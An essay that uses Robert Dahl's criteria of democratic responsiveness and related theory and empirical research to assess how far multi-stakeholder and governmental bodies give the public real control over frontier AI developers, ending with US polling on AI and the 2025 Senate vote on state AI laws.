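# Many-stakeholder oversight of frontier AI, judged by Dahl's test of responsiveness

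## Dahl's test: what makes a government responsive

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few organizations can build them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe a small group of competing private companies, and the three they name, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, still lead the field. These companies, known as developers or labs, decide which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. Some promise in their mission statements to serve the public interest, but Cohen and Suzor point out that agreement on the phrase hides disagreement about what it means. The practical questions are therefore who decides what the public interest requires, how people settle disputes about it, and who has to answer for the decision.

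Several arrangements exist to oversee the companies' choices, and governments, companies and researchers have proposed more. They range from an accord between companies and the White House to a European code of practice, United Nations forums and assemblies of ordinary citizens. Many are multi-stakeholder arrangements, in which some mix of companies, governments, civil society groups and experts helps make the rules or advises on them. People disagree about whether the public has any control over the results. One view is that including more voices produces better rules. Another, which Cohen and Suzor take in part from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on citizen participation, is that powerful organizations invite people in so they can claim to have considered every side, and then carry on as before.

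The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1915–2014) spent much of his career studying what a country must have before its citizens can control the people who govern them. He answered with a list of institutions that one can check for. Dahl reserved the word "democracy" for an ideal and used "polyarchy" for the large representative systems that come closest to it. "Polyarchy", from the Greek for "rule by many", is an old word that he and his colleague Charles Lindblom revived in 1953.

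### Responsiveness and its eight guarantees

Dahl (1971), in *Polyarchy*, assumes that a key characteristic of democracy is the "continuing responsiveness of the government to the preferences of its citizens", whom the government must treat as political equals. A ruler who happens to want what the people want this year does not meet the "continuing" condition, because nothing would make the ruler follow them if they changed their minds. A government that follows only the opinions of the rich or the well connected does not treat its citizens as political equals. Dahl treated full responsiveness to all citizens as a limit, like a perfect vacuum, against which to measure real cases, and he did not suppose that any country reaches it.

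Dahl argued that a government stays responsive only if all citizens have the opportunity to form preferences, to express them to one another and to the government (alone or by acting together), and to have the government weigh them equally, whatever their content and whoever holds them. He thought these three conditions were probably not sufficient. They might arise by themselves in a village, but among millions of people they depend on institutions, and Dahl named eight guarantees that a society has to provide.

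| Guarantee | To form preferences | To signify them | To have them weighed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to form and join organizations | yes | yes | yes |
| Freedom of expression | yes | yes | yes |
| Right to vote | yes | yes | yes |
| Right of political leaders to compete for support | yes | yes | yes, and for votes |
| Alternative sources of information | yes | yes | yes |
| Eligibility for public office | | yes | yes |
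| Free and fair elections | | yes | yes |
| Institutions that make policy depend on votes and other expressions of preference | | | yes |

Dahl considered the links in this table too evident to need explaining, but it is less evident why the right to vote, or the right of leaders to compete, should matter before anyone has a preference to express. Presumably these rights matter then because people find out what they want partly by listening to rival leaders who need their votes and so have a reason to tell them what the government leaves out.

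The guarantee in the bottom row supports only the equal weighing of preferences, and it is easy to overlook. People can have the other seven guarantees, speak freely and even vote, without the people in charge being obliged to act on what they heard.

### Contestation and inclusion

Dahl used two scales to describe how the eight guarantees can vary. Contestation is the open, protected opportunity to oppose those in power and compete to replace them. Inclusion, which Dahl calls "inclusiveness," is the proportion of the population that has this opportunity on more or less equal terms.

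A country can do well on one scale and badly on the other. Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had highly developed contestation among a tiny fraction of its people, but most of the rest could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884, or later. When Dahl was writing, Switzerland had some of the most open political competition in the world but did not let women vote in national elections. The Soviet Union had universal suffrage but almost no contestation. Dahl thought that a government's opponents have more freedom under tolerant rulers with a narrow suffrage than under complete repression with universal suffrage, so ranking countries by suffrage alone gives odd results.

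Dahl named the four combinations of high and low contestation and inclusion. A closed hegemony has little of either. An inclusive hegemony lets nearly everyone take part but allows no opposition. In a competitive oligarchy, a few people compete openly for power. A polyarchy scores high on both scales, and by Dahl's count about two dozen of the world's 140 independent countries fully qualified in 1969. Some theorists, most notably Joseph Schumpeter, hold that democracy is essentially competition among elites for votes, but Dahl's definition of responsiveness requires more.

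The terms "competitive oligarchy" and "inclusive hegemony" can also describe arrangements outside national politics. A standards committee where a handful of AI companies argue hard with each other, and nobody else has a seat, looks like a competitive oligarchy. A consultation that accepts comments from anyone, but where the sponsor alone decides and nobody can challenge the decision, looks like an inclusive hegemony. Adding more companies to the committee would bring more debate but still exclude the public, and the sponsor of the consultation could ignore additional comments as freely as before.

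### Seven institutions, and why they must be in force

By the time of his fullest statement, Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and Its Critics*, had recast the guarantees as seven institutions that together make a polyarchy:

1. Elected officials. The constitution gives control over policy decisions to officials whom citizens elect.
2. Free and fair elections. Citizens choose those officials, and remove them peacefully, in fairly frequent votes with little coercion.
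3. Inclusive suffrage. Practically all adults may vote.
4. The right to run for office. Most adults may stand for the posts that the elections fill.
5. Freedom of expression. Citizens may criticize officials, the government, the political, economic and social system, and the dominant ideology.
6. Alternative information. Sources exist that neither the government nor any other single group monopolizes.
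7. Associational autonomy. Citizens may form and join independent associations, including parties and interest groups, that try to influence the government by competing in elections and by other peaceful means.

Dahl adjusted the list over the years, and one change has some bearing on how to use it. *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, a lecture from five years earlier (Dahl 1984), had no item for elected officials and instead listed a relatively high responsiveness of the government to voters and election results. That version puts the hoped-for effect among the causes. The 1989 version contains only things that one can look for before knowing how any decision turned out. As a result, the concept does not directly include the actual responsiveness of governments to citizens, as Charles Kenney notes in the encyclopedia entry *Polyarchy*. A country might have all seven institutions and still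 follow its citizens poorly. A body can therefore do better on having the institutions than on making decisions that move with public preferences, or the reverse.

Dahl counted a right as an institution only if it was enforced. In the 1984 lecture, he said free speech exists as an institution only if citizens have a legal claim to speak on political matters, officials have a duty to uphold that claim, by punishing violators if necessary, and courts enforce it. He contrasted this with the Soviet Constitution, where most political rights were abstract. *On Democracy* (Dahl 1998) repeats that a promise in writing, in law or even in a constitution is not enough, and that the trappings of democracy are a façade where citizens cannot use their rights in practice.

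This follows from the word "continuing". Citizens most need political rights against the people in power, who also have the strongest motive to set those rights aside. If rulers can withdraw a right whenever it becomes awkward, citizens can lose it just when they need it. The same applies to a company that publicly promises to consult outsiders or disclose its test results. Even if the promise is sincere and the company keeps it for years, it gives the public no control until somebody other than the company can enforce it.

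The Soviet Union also shows how elections can fail when the other institutions are missing. It held regular elections in which nearly all adults could vote, and they did. But the vote decided nothing because citizens lacked alternative information and free association. The authorities controlled the press and permitted only one party, so a voter who disliked the official candidate could not read the case against that candidate in a newspaper or nominate another through a different party.

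Present-day cases are usually less stark. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates governments with the help of some 4,200 scholars and country experts, uses the term "electoral autocracy" for states that hold elections but lack too many of the conditions that make them count. There were 57 such states in 2025, including Russia, with a combined 3.8 billion inhabitants, according to the analysis site Re: Russia, which cites the institute's *Democracy Report 2026*. The institute also classes India as an electoral autocracy. Radiance Weekly, in *India Ranked 'Electoral Autocracy' as Global Democracy Declines*, lists declines in freedom of expression, media independence and the space for civil society, which are close to Dahl's conditions of expression, information and association. Yet Indian voters took away the governing party's outright majority in 2024, which no Soviet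 electorate could have done. Two people who both accept Dahl's list could classify India differently, depending on how much they think weak information has undermined its elections.

### The democratic process and control of the agenda

Polyarchy is Dahl's account of what large countries have managed so far. It is based on his description of an ideal democratic process, which has five criteria that its institutions are meant to approach. O'Flynn and Sood, in *What Would Dahl Say?*, quote the criteria from Dahl's 1989 book to judge citizens' panels by them.

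Effective participation means that citizens have adequate and equal opportunities throughout the process to put questions on the agenda and to give reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Voting equality means that, at the decisive stage, each citizen's choice counts equally and only those choices count. Enlightened understanding means that citizens have an adequate and equal chance to find out, in the time the decision allows, which option would best serve their interests. Inclusion requires the demos, the people entitled to a say, to contain all adults subject to its binding decisions. The last criterion, control of the agenda, means that only the demos has the opportunity to decide how matters come up for decision.

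Dahl explained the need for agenda control with a story in *On Democracy*. Some members of an association want its largest property owners to prevail whatever the majority thinks. Giving the rich extra votes would be too blatant, so they draft a constitution that gives every member an equal right to speak, learn about the issues and vote. But the general meeting can discuss and vote only on matters that an executive committee has already placed on the agenda, and only the largest property owners may sit on the committee. The committee can then protect its members without rigging votes, by never bringing forward a proposal that would hurt them.

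The story rules out a committee that the members cannot override. Dahl asks for *final* control, meaning that members can reopen any policy if they choose. A committee can still draft the agenda from week to week, provided that the members can add to its list or replace it.

The citizens of a country cannot all gather in one place to add items to the agenda. In *On Democracy*, Dahl described the best available substitute, which he called highly imperfect: citizens elect the top officials and can dismiss them at a later election if they ignore what people care about. By then he had shortened his list of institutions to six, merging suffrage and the right to run for office into "inclusive citizenship", and he matched each institution to the criteria it serves. Five of the six serve control of the agenda, more than serve any other criterion. These five include expression, information and association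 as well as elections, since an issue that nobody can write about or organize around will rarely reach a ballot. A later article, *Agenda Democracy* (2023), extends the idea by treating an agenda as more than the list of final options, and argues that many democratic countries have institutions that systematically keep their agendas undemocratic.

Companies hold this power over most of the public input they invite on AI. According to interviews with practitioners that Cohen and Suzor cite, commercial labs briefly consulted the public on narrow matters, and seldom while still deciding which problem to work on. The firms kept the right to choose the questions and to judge whether an answer was feasible. If people may choose how a chatbot should handle a delicate topic but may not ask whether the company should train the next model, they are in roughly the same position as the members of Dahl's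 association, who could vote freely but only on what the committee let through.

Dahl wrote that no state meets all five criteria and that none is likely to. The Wire's *Democracy Declines Globally, India Among Largest Electoral Autocracies* reports that, for the first time in 50 years, V-Dem's annual report, in its 2026 edition, does not count the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, as a liberal democracy. It would be unfair to hold an AI standards body to an ideal without holding Congress to it too.

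### From a country to an oversight body

One obvious objection is that an oversight body is not a country. In *Polyarchy*, Dahl developed his argument only for national governments. He allowed that parts of it could apply to trade unions, firms and churches. He thought they might also apply to international organizations, though he later had strong doubts about how democratic these could be. He also thought small units need fewer institutions. A committee or a club can be highly democratic with no parties and hardly any elected officials, because the participants settle nearly everything themselves at meetings.

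A safety board with a dozen members does not qualify for that exemption, despite its small size. Dahl's committee can manage without elections because its members decide for themselves, whereas a board that writes safety rules for models used around the world decides for people who have no seat on it.

"Everybody else" is harder to define. Dahl's criterion of inclusion covers the adults who are subject to a binding decision. For a rule on AI developers, this cannot mean only the few companies that must follow it, because a committee of those companies would then be perfectly inclusive. O'Flynn and Sood describe a similar puzzle over a citizens' panel on school reform in Northern Ireland. The organizers admitted only parents of school-age children, although future parents would live under the reforms and all taxpayers would help pay for them. For AI, Cohen and Suzor define "public stakeholders"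 broadly, as people and groups outside a firm who feel the effects of its products, depend on them or have an interest in them. This broad definition seems better for frontier models, whose harms can reach people who never used one. But its boundary is vague and, as Cohen and Suzor concede, keeps moving as new uses appear.

Multi-stakeholder bodies have a more specific problem with equality. On a board with four seats for developers, three for governments, two for civil society groups and one for a university, a company with one seat would have a tenth of the votes. Several million people represented by one civil society seat could, in principle, have the same share. Dahl's standard forbids giving a preference more or less weight because of its source, but allocating seats by category does this. O'Flynn and Sood argue in a footnote that an institution that draws mostly on stakeholders cannot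 count as democratic because it breaches political equality too severely.

That verdict applies to the body taken alone. O'Flynn and Sood also say that no one should expect each democratic institution to meet all five criteria, and that the framework as a whole matters most in the end. An unequal board may do no harm to political equality if it only advises an elected parliament that can ignore it. In his 1984 lecture, Dahl discussed a harder case, Stein Rokkan's account of Norway, in which the cabinet was one of four parties at a bargaining table, alongside labor, business and farmers. Dahl granted that such systems have great advantages, but he could find no satisfactory way to reconcile them with democratic criteria where they put crucial public matters beyond the control of voters and their representatives.

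Applying Dahl's test to a body that oversees frontier AI means answering some fairly concrete questions. Who appoints its members, and who can dismiss them? Can anyone outside put a question on its agenda, or make it reopen one? Can outsiders get information that the companies do not control, and organize against a decision without fear of punishment? Do any of these arrangements still hold when a company or a ministry would prefer that they did not? An elected legislature can also fail on some of these points.

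## Elite competition, expert rule and delegation

Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist, asked much less of democracy than Dahl did. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he defined the democratic method as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". This reversed an older doctrine, in which the people hold definite opinions on each question and elect representatives to carry them out. In his view, voters produce a government and occasionally remove one, but they do not decide issues, and they can normally control their leaders only by refusing to re-elect them.

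Schumpeter thought that what passes for the will of the people is largely manufactured. Groups with something to gain create opinion by the methods of commercial advertising, and they have more scope to do so in politics than in commerce. A smoker eventually notices that a cigarette is bad, however attractive the advertising, but the public can seldom test a fateful political decision at leisure and with limited harm. He compared parties to department stores because a party chooses its principles as a store chooses its brands, and might choose others if they won more votes.

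Public wishes still have some influence in this account. The unemployed may want benefits for decades without effect, until a leader sees that the demand could win votes and adds it to what Schumpeter called the "competitive offering". Leaders then serve the public incidentally, much as firms feed people in the course of making profits. How well this competition serves the public depends on who is free to compete.

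Even this thin definition excludes some popular arrangements. Schumpeter described a monarch who appoints and dismisses ministers and is so well liked that the electorate votes down every proposal for change. He did not count this as democracy, because a rival would have no way to compete for the monarch's place. By the same reasoning, an AI company that most people trust would fail Schumpeter's test as well as Dahl's. The two tests differ on inclusion. Schumpeter explicitly did not define democracy by how many people could vote, so a country where a few candidates compete for the votes of a small electorate could pass his test, while Dahl would call it a competitive oligarchy.

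William Robinson, an American sociologist, applied this kind of criticism to polyarchy, Dahl's own term. *Promoting Polyarchy* (1996) examines American policy in the Philippines, Chile, Nicaragua and Haiti, where Washington moved from supporting dictators to supporting elections. In Robinson's account, a small group rules in a polyarchy, and ordinary people take part only by choosing leaders in elections that rival elites manage. He argued that such elections leave the distribution of wealth unchanged and make an unequal order more stable because the people appear to consent to it.

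This is unfair as a description of Dahl's concept and fits Schumpeter's much better. Dahl's list includes independent associations and sources of information, partly so that people outside the elite can compete for power, and his ideal requires citizens to have final control of the agenda. But Robinson's charge is also about how countries with these institutions work in practice, and citing Dahl's definition does not rebut that. Money can narrow the choice of candidates without anyone breaking a rule. Manley, using Marxist class analysis, made a related argument in *Neo-Pluralism* that Dahl and Lindblom's pluralism, the view that power in America is spread among many competing groups, fails to account for political and economic inequality.

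Elite competition, which Schumpeter recommended and Robinson condemned, is a system in which the public at most chooses among rival leaders or suppliers, who decide what to offer.

### Issues that never come up

Dahl provided the best-known evidence for pluralism in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He traced who got their way in decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and found that different people prevailed on different issues. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied a year later in "Two Faces of Power", which Clarence Stone (2006) describes as offering an alternative to both elitism and pluralism.

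Bachrach and Baratz accepted that people exercise power when they defeat others over a contested decision. They added that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to matters that cannot hurt them, so that the contested decision never takes place. Their example was a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing there, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or finding no allies. A researcher who studies power by counting who won disputes would miss this case, because no dispute occurred.

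Silence in a meeting can mean that demands were suppressed, but it can also mean that people are content, and it is easy to imagine suppression where there is none. Two fairly good ways to tell the difference are to look for people who tried to raise an issue and failed, and to read the rules on who may propose business. Dahl's later criterion of agenda control allows for the possibility that demands are kept off the agenda.

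Charles Lindblom, who had revived the word "polyarchy" with Dahl, came to think that business has an advantage no other group can match, which he called the privileged position of business in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to employ. Governments depend on those decisions because voters punish them for unemployment. The law can forbid a company to do something but cannot easily order it to invest, so officials have to offer inducements, and they look after the needs of business without being lobbied. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books faulted liberal political scientists for putting corporations in the same category as unions and churches, as though all were at least potentially equal in influence. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates the advantage of business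 with a recent example, Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg and the company's dealings with the social democratic government there.

Lindblom's critics object that business is not one actor and that executives often disagree. In AI, a firm that sells chips and a firm that rents them may want different rules, and a government can use such divisions. It has less power to regulate when all the developers want the same thing, such as the freedom to train a new model without a license, and each could build its next data center in another country.

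### Does American policy follow the middle?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure who influences US policy. Their data contain 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002 in which pollsters asked national samples whether they favored a particular policy change. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. They added the positions of 43 organized interest groups and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

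The preferences of average citizens, elites and interest groups each predict policy when taken alone, with coefficients of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59 respectively. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, while those for elites and interest groups fell only to 0.76 and 0.56. They concluded that average citizens get the policies they favor only because richer people favor them too. Journalists summed this up as "oligarchy", a word Gilens and Page did not use for their result.

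Much of the argument since then has been about how alike the two income groups are. Their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for errors that the two measures share. It is hard to separate the influence of two groups that nearly always want the same thing. Omar Bashir (2015) tested Gilens and Page's method on artificial data with the same correlation, in which he had set each group's true influence. When he gave average citizens a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of elites, the method still produced an estimate of essentially zero for them in over 20 percent of trials. The problem went away when he made the two groups less alike. He also pointed out that Gilens and Page's full model explains less than a tenth of the variation in policy outcomes, which makes "domination" by any group in it hard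 to support.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted agreements and disagreements instead of using regression. Majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals and disagreed on the other 185.

| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Middle in favor, rich opposed (78) | 20 | 58 |
| Rich in favor, middle opposed (107) | 40 | 67 |

The rich got their way in 98 disagreements and the middle in 87, or 53 percent against 47, a gap that could easily be chance. But the government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich wanted and 26 percent of those that only the middle wanted. In 67 of its 87 wins, the middle opposed a change and the government did not adopt it. American institutions make it hard to pass anything, which helps whoever prefers things as they are, and in these disagreements that was more often the middle.

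Peter Enns challenged the finding by arguing that people in the middle usually get what they want anyway. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favored adopted. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns (2015) answered that this result came from 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal treatment in those cases would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of the proposals.

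The most thorough criticism comes from Enns (2026), *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*. Gilens had also done an analysis restricted to proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this restriction creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in each of two sets of data disappears when they are combined. Proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do pass more often on average, but the selection means that support for them among the poor tends to be low. Proposals that the poor like more pass less often, although support among the poor tends to be high. Within each set, more support among the poor can go with a better chance of adoption, but pooling the sets hides this relationship. When Enns simulated a government that gave both groups exactly equal influence,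 Gilens's approach wrongly found almost no response to the poor and a strong response to the affluent.

Enns does not claim to have proved the opposite. After he corrected for the paradox, the analysis wrongly credited both groups when he simulated a government that followed only one. The groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whose influence counts. The data do show that the opinion of the public as a whole predicts policy, even after Enns accounts for interest groups. In his model, the coefficient is 3.11 for the general public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference within the margin of error. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015, taking partisan bias into account, and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

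This evidence does not refute Robinson's charge against Congress. The 90th percentile of family income was just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn, so the surveys cannot measure the influence of billionaires or the owners of large AI companies. The polls also cover only questions that pollsters thought to ask, so an issue that powerful people kept out of politics may be missing from the data. The sensible reading is that the evidence no longer supports the claim that American policy ignores average voters, but nobody has established how closely policy follows them. An AI oversight body does not have to outperform a perfectly responsive legislature, but it cannot excuse its own lack of public control by claiming that research has proved Congress has none either.

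### Choosing from a fixed menu

An invented example shows how a fair vote can leave people with little control. Suppose the only question is how fast AI development should go, on a ten-point scale. Three suppliers offer speeds of 7, 8 and 9, and nobody else can enter. Everyone votes for the option nearest to the speed they want, and all votes count equally.

If the median voter, the one with half the electorate on either side, wants a speed of 3, option 7 wins. More than half of the voters want less than 7.5, so they are closer to 7 than to 8 or 9. If the median shifts to 5, option 7 still wins, so a two-point change in public opinion doesn't change the outcome. If the median shifts to 8, the outcome changes, because option 8 beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

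A researcher who observed only the move from 5 to 8 would report that the system responds to the public, while one who observed only the move from 3 to 5 would report that it does not, and both would have their facts right. Voters can choose among the options offered, but over most of the scale they cannot change those options. Instead of slowing down, the suppliers can also persuade voters that 7 is what they wanted, which is roughly what Schumpeter meant by a manufactured will.

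Free entry would change the result. With the median voter at 3, a newcomer who offered 6 would beat option 7, because everyone who wanted less than 6.5 would prefer the newcomer. An offer of 5 could then beat 6, and so on down to 3, the only position no rival could defeat in a two-way vote. Economists call this the median voter theorem. It works reliably only when people disagree along a single scale, and contests with several candidates can be less predictable. Still, the threat of a newcomer might make the supplier at 7 slow down.

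The newcomer has to be able to enter in practice, though. Schumpeter wrote that everyone is free to compete for leadership in the sense that "everyone is free to start another textile mill", but starting a frontier AI company is much harder than starting a mill. Even if many companies could enter, they might all find that speed is profitable and choose speeds near the top of the scale, whereas a political party can offer a speed of 3 without having to make money from it.

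Customers' choices add up differently from votes, which weakens the argument some people make that customers already control AI companies by choosing which products to buy. Suppose that 60 percent of customers buy from the supplier at 7 because it is the slowest. The suppliers at 8 and 9 stay in business with the remaining 40 percent, and AI development as a whole still goes as fast as 9. In an election, the losing options would have to give way. Customers' influence also depends on how much they spend, so one large corporate buyer can outweigh thousands of individuals, and people who buy nothing have no influence even if they lose their jobs because of the product. Markets do have an advantage, which Schumpeter's cigarette example illustrates. A user can find out within a day that a chatbot writes badly and switch to another, but few users can tell from using it whether the company rushed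 its safety tests.

### Unelected bodies that voters can still reach

The most serious objection to applying Dahl's test to AI oversight is that much of ordinary government seems to fail it. Unelected central bankers and aviation inspectors make decisions with enormous consequences, on technical grounds that most citizens could not follow. Most people in democracies still regard their authority as legitimate. If that authority is acceptable, one might ask why a board of AI experts should need the public's permission.

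The usual answer is the delegation chain, the line of appointment, instruction and removal that runs from voters through elected officials to an unelected body. In the United States, the president nominates the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and the Senate confirms them. Congress gave the bank its goals of stable prices and maximum employment and can change them by passing a law. A governor's full term is fourteen years, which is deliberately longer than a president can normally serve, because a government facing an election might be tempted to cut interest rates to create a short boom. The public therefore has very little say over any particular interest rate, but it still has a say in the bank's goals through its representatives.

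Dahl's test is whether people whom voters can remove are able to change a body's purpose, members or decisions. The body does not have to hold elections or follow the latest poll. Voters' influence can be indirect and weak. For example, all the member states would have to agree to amend the treaty that sets the European Central Bank's main goal, so voters in any one country have much less influence over that goal than Americans have over the Federal Reserve's.

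Aviation shows how a chain of delegation can fail and how elected officials can repair it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let some of Boeing's own employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Many critics saw signs of capture, in which firms steer their regulator away from its public purpose. Congress held hearings and in 2020 passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over delegated certification. Congress did not need Boeing's consent to change the rules. It could not have rewritten the charter of a purely private certifier, though it could have passed a law to replace that certifier.

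The objection therefore defends a government agency with an AI mandate, which can trace its authority through a chain of delegation to elected officials, but not a board that companies create and can dissolve. Delegation also passes on any faults in the elected government. If legislators listened only to donors, a perfectly obedient agency would carry out donors' wishes.

### Dahl on guardianship

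A bolder position holds that experts need no such chain, because they know better. Dahl called rule by those thought to have superior knowledge and virtue "guardianship". He traced the idea to Plato and took it seriously as the main rival to democracy. *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) examines guardianship in nuclear strategy, where it looked most convincing. The subject was technical and secret, and ordinary citizens knew very little about it. Decisions might have to be made within minutes, and a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. A supporter of guardianship could argue that we do not let just anyone fly a plane, so we should not give everyone a say in nuclear strategy either.

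Dahl replies that guardians would need more than technical knowledge. They would also have to understand which ends are worth pursuing and be disposed to pursue them instead of private advantage. A physicist may know exactly what a warhead does to a city, but that gives the physicist no special authority on whether a country should threaten to destroy one, or how much risk to its own people it should accept to deter an enemy. Many of the supposedly technical judgments about nuclear weapons were also partly guesses about how frightened leaders would behave in a war that nobody had fought. Even if a country could find people with the right knowledge and character, it would still need a way to choose them and to remove them when power changed them.

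Dahl distinguished guardianship from delegation. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice can still ask for a second opinion or refuse the operation, but one who gives the surgeon permanent authority to decide which operations to perform has given up control. Dahl thought that Americans had done something like this with nuclear weapons. Although they continued to elect presidents and legislators, a small group made the crucial choices with so little public discussion that the delegation was largely a fiction. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the delegation chain, because a formal line back to the voters may give voters no control when the subject is secret and difficult enough.

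Frontier AI has some of the same features, and people make the same case for expert control. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out that case before arguing for a mixture of expertise and public participation. The case is that scientific questions are settled by evidence rather than by vote, that exaggerated fears and hopes distort what the public believes about AI, and that the technology changes faster than democratic bodies deliberate. One of the paper's examples is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments put epidemiologists' judgment ahead of public opinion in imposing lockdowns. The example seems to support Dahl at least as well. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but weighing those infections against months of lost schooling took political judgment, and in most democracies elected governments gave the orders and later faced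 the voters.

The argument from speed is harder to dismiss. If a model begins to behave dangerously, someone must be able to shut it down without waiting for a parliament. That justifies letting an expert act first, but not letting the expert decide what counts as an acceptable danger or exempting the decision from later review.

### Six questions for every case

Cohen and Suzor say the public needs three things to contest a company's decisions about AI: the capability to organize, a separation of powers, and access to alternative and independent information. They add that not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticizes proposals for public input that would bind OpenAI only if OpenAI decided so. It argues that real democracy involves people struggling over power and resources,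 and at its best moderates that struggle. The six questions below therefore concern power more than the quality of discussion, and they apply in the same way to a legislature and a company's advisory panel.

1. **Who can appoint, remove or overrule the people who decide?** A complete delegation chain to voters counts, even a long one. A company's promise to listen does not, if the company can dismiss the listeners.
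2. **Who sets the agenda?** Outsiders should be able to add a question, including whether to build something at all, and to reopen one that the body has settled.
3. **Is criticism protected?** Employees, researchers and rival groups need to be able to object without losing a job, a contract or access to the models, and someone other than the target of the criticism has to enforce that protection.
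4. **Is there information that the developers do not control?** An evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show, and publishes only with its permission, adds less than one with a legal right to look.
5. **Can new groups organize and gain a seat?** This is the question of free entry. A fixed list of participants may be varied and still shut out the people whom the next model affects.
6. **Do decisions change when public preferences change?** Agreement with the polls at one moment is weak evidence, since it may be a coincidence. Better evidence is a case in which the public moved away from what the developers wanted and the decision moved with it.

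## Elected legislatures and public opinion on AI

American voters can vote out members of Congress, and between elections they can criticize them and organize against them. Congress therefore does well on several of the six questions, whatever its record on AI. It is harder to say whether its decisions on frontier AI change when public preferences do. Since 2025, pollsters have asked Americans about AI often enough, and legislators have introduced enough AI bills, to allow a rough comparison.

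### What Americans tell pollsters

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 8, 2026). Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in all five, so the result does not depend on one pollster's wording. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

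Polls have found majority support for specific AI policies as well as worry about AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favored a pause in AI development and data center construction so that safeguards could come first. It also cites a Quinnipiac finding that 86 percent would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development."

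In a 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked about 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. This is better evidence than answers to a question that mentions only the benefits of regulation, because respondents also had to consider a drawback. But slower development is a mild drawback, and neither Gallup's question nor Quinnipiac's phrase tests whether people would accept a higher bill, a lost job or a Chinese lead in exchange for safety.

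Small changes in a question's wording can greatly affect poll results. The Quinnipiac and Wall Street Journal figures for what sounds like much the same idea differ by 29 points. Part of the gap probably comes from the phrase "independent safety standards", which hardly anyone dislikes and which could describe the work of a federal agency, a private auditor or a committee of engineers. "Immediate federal regulation" is more specific about who would act and when. Oddly, more people favored a pause than favored immediate regulation, though it is hard to see who would impose a pause without regulating. If the Journal worded the question as Austin summarizes it, some respondents may have been objecting to a data center near their homes.

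Sampling error is a smaller problem. A random sample of 1,000 people, a common size for a national poll, has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so even the 57 percent would very likely remain a majority. The polls are good evidence that most Americans want some restraint on AI and would accept some delay to get it, but they provide almost no evidence about which agency Americans think should impose it, or whether they think that agency should be able to forbid a release.

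They are also a poor measure of salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote. Suppose that 80 percent of a state's voters favor mandatory testing of AI models and 10 percent oppose it. One in fifty supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with one in four opponents, because many opponents work in the industry or own shares in it. A senator who counted only votes would side with the opponents, since backing the tests would gain 1.6 percent of the electorate and lose 2.5 percent.

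Nobody has published figures like these for AI, and at least one senator seems to have judged differently. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made AI a defining issue of his 2026 re-election race, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). His state is at the center of arguments about data centers and jobs. Schumpeter expected public wishes to reach policy in this way, through politicians competing for votes.

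### The moratorium and the state laws

The clearest vote on AI in Congress so far was on whether to block state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. Governors and attorneys general of both parties objected that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state ones. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

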